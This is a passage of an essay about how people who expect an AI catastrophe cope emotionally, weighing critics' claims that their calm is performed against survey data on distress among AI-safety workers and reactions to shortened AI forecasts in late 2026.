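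The second reader was also puzzled by people who say they have no control over the outcome and then spend all their working hours trying to change it. The puzzle mostly goes away if "control" means being able to decide the outcome alone. A nurse can't end an epidemic, and can sleep at night knowing that, but the nurse's shifts still save some patients. Similar reasoning applies to Woden's job, provided that the field as a whole has some chance of succeeding. If he thought it had none, the reader would be right to find his work strange.

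### The charge of performed fear

In *the cozy catastrophists of cosplay doomerism*, the Velcro City writer gives a harsher explanation for the calm. The writer calls the interviewees overgrown children "performing a fear they don't really feel", because nothing has ever frightened them enough to teach them what fear is like. Most of them, the writer says, have comfortable jobs in a dubious field, and they are calm because they live at a safe distance from the harms AI is already doing. The writer compares them to people in the fossil fuel business who have persuaded themselves that they should deal with global warming by burning the rest of the fuel. The writer sees real fear of AI in the residents who turn up at town meetings to stop data centres near their homes.

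Brennan had conceded some of this in advance. They call AI doom "a remarkably cozy catastrophe", and contrast it with historical ones in which people starved, watched their children die, or died slowly of smallpox or infected wounds. People with enough slack to worry about AI are waiting for the end in a world of wealth and relative peace. The Velcro City writer notes that the science fiction author Brian Aldiss coined the phrase "cosy catastrophe" for stories whose hero has a pretty good time while everyone else dies. The interviewees' situation is a little different, since they expect to die too. But their comfort makes it easier to be philosophical, and someone who already struggles to pay the rent couldn't take Kasten's advice about the whiskey.

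Comfort is poor evidence of insincerity, though. Gray has a degenerative disease, so it is hard to argue that nothing has ever frightened him. The town meetings are weak evidence too. Residents may go partly because they are afraid and partly because an evening's effort could stop the data centre, whereas an operations manager has no access to a meeting that will decide whether anyone builds superintelligence. The critics' objections also conflict. Brennan's reader doubts the interviewees because they have changed so little, while the Velcro City writer criticises them for spending more freely, even though spending one's savings is one of the few changes that would be a mistake if the fear were false.

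A better reason for doubt is that people whose salaries and social lives depend on a belief can keep it without testing it very hard, even if they are sincere. Brennan made much the same point about CFAR in 2016.

In *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?*, Wennerberg (2026) accepts that AI safety researchers are sincere but thinks they communicate badly. Evan Hubinger, an alignment lead at the AI company Anthropic, wrote, for example, that he and others there "really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans", and he put the chance above 10% within the next decade. Wennerberg thought this sounded like a fun little fact, such as that many of the staff enjoy the card game *Magic: the Gathering*. So the calm that helps people get through the day can make their warnings harder to believe.

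### How common the calm is

Brennan's article can't show how many people cope this well, because Brennan chose to write about people who do. The editors go too far when they write that people who expect humanity to have only a few years left are "for the most part" surprisingly well-adjusted. In *feelings about the end of the world*, by contrast, one person feels normal much of the time but sometimes looks down and finds the vertigo overwhelming, and another occasionally cries when thinking through what the future might look like.

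Spencer Greenberg, who hosts the Clearer Thinking podcast, has described a survey of 80 people working on existential risk, AI safety, animal welfare and other causes. The median respondent reported six psychological problems. Of the respondents, 68% had difficulty switching off from work, 60% felt like impostors, 59% reported burnout, 56% guilt and 54% anxiety. About half (52%) said such problems hurt their effectiveness at least moderately, and 45% had considered cutting back or leaving. Few seemed to have a clinical disorder, but most were functioning under chronic strain.

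Only 22% reported fear of death. This fits Brennan's account better than the other figures do, since it suggests that even people under strain may have found a way to live with the prospect of dying, and that work and guilt trouble them more. But some respondents work on animal welfare or other causes and may not expect to die early. The sample is also small, and people with problems may have been more likely to respond.

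One commenter doubted that existential risk explains the figures in Greenberg's survey, and compared them with figures for early-career academics found with GPT's help. In an international survey of 7,600 postdoctoral researchers by the journal Nature, 51% had considered leaving because of work-related mental health concerns. An analysis of nine studies, covering 15,626 PhD students, found clinically significant symptoms of depression in 24%, while 29% of Greenberg's respondents reported hopelessness or depression. Among 222 doctoral researchers in the Berlin area, 24% were severely or very severely lonely, though that survey took place during the COVID-19 pandemic. In Greenberg's survey, 32% reported loneliness or isolation. The studies asked different questions, so small differences between these percentages mean little.

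Another commenter objected that academics suffer from low pay and insecure jobs, which are less of a problem in a well-funded field like AI safety. Similar distress among people in AI safety would therefore point to the subject itself. But secure jobs in AI safety are scarce too. By one estimate, self-described AI safety organisations had about 1,100 full-time workers in 2025, and people who run training programmes expected 2,000 to 2,500 places on research fellowships in 2026, many of them short or part-time. That supports Brennan's earlier point that it is hard to find a place in the field. People who have to apply for a new position every few months would probably be anxious even if they worked on something harmless.

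### The shorter forecasts of November 2026

On 10 November 2026 the AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, shortened its forecasts. Wennerberg reported the next day that its members now expect AI that can match the staff of an AI company to arrive in 2027 if development continues on its current path. In response, the safety researcher Buck Shlegeris estimated a perhaps 20% chance that misaligned AI would stop people from going about life normally within a year. His estimate includes death, enslavement, and the side effects of war or released bioweapons.

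For those who accept the forecast, the question of how to live has become more pressing, but an earlier date changes life expectancy less than one might expect. In the 47-year example, moving an even chance of catastrophe from five years away to two lowers the average from 26 years to 24.5. Raising the chance from 50% to 80%, with the date still five years away, lowers it to about 13. The date matters much more for plans. Someone halfway through a four-year degree, or deciding whether to have a child now or later, has to plan very differently for two years than for five.

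Shorter forecasts also strain some ways of coping more than others. One person was briefly afraid on first encountering the arguments a few years ago, then controlled the fear mostly with reasons why language models would not scale up to superintelligence. When those reasons stopped feeling convincing, the person began having nightmares and feared they would get worse as the models improved. Gray already expects the models to kill him, so his attitude doesn't depend on them falling short.
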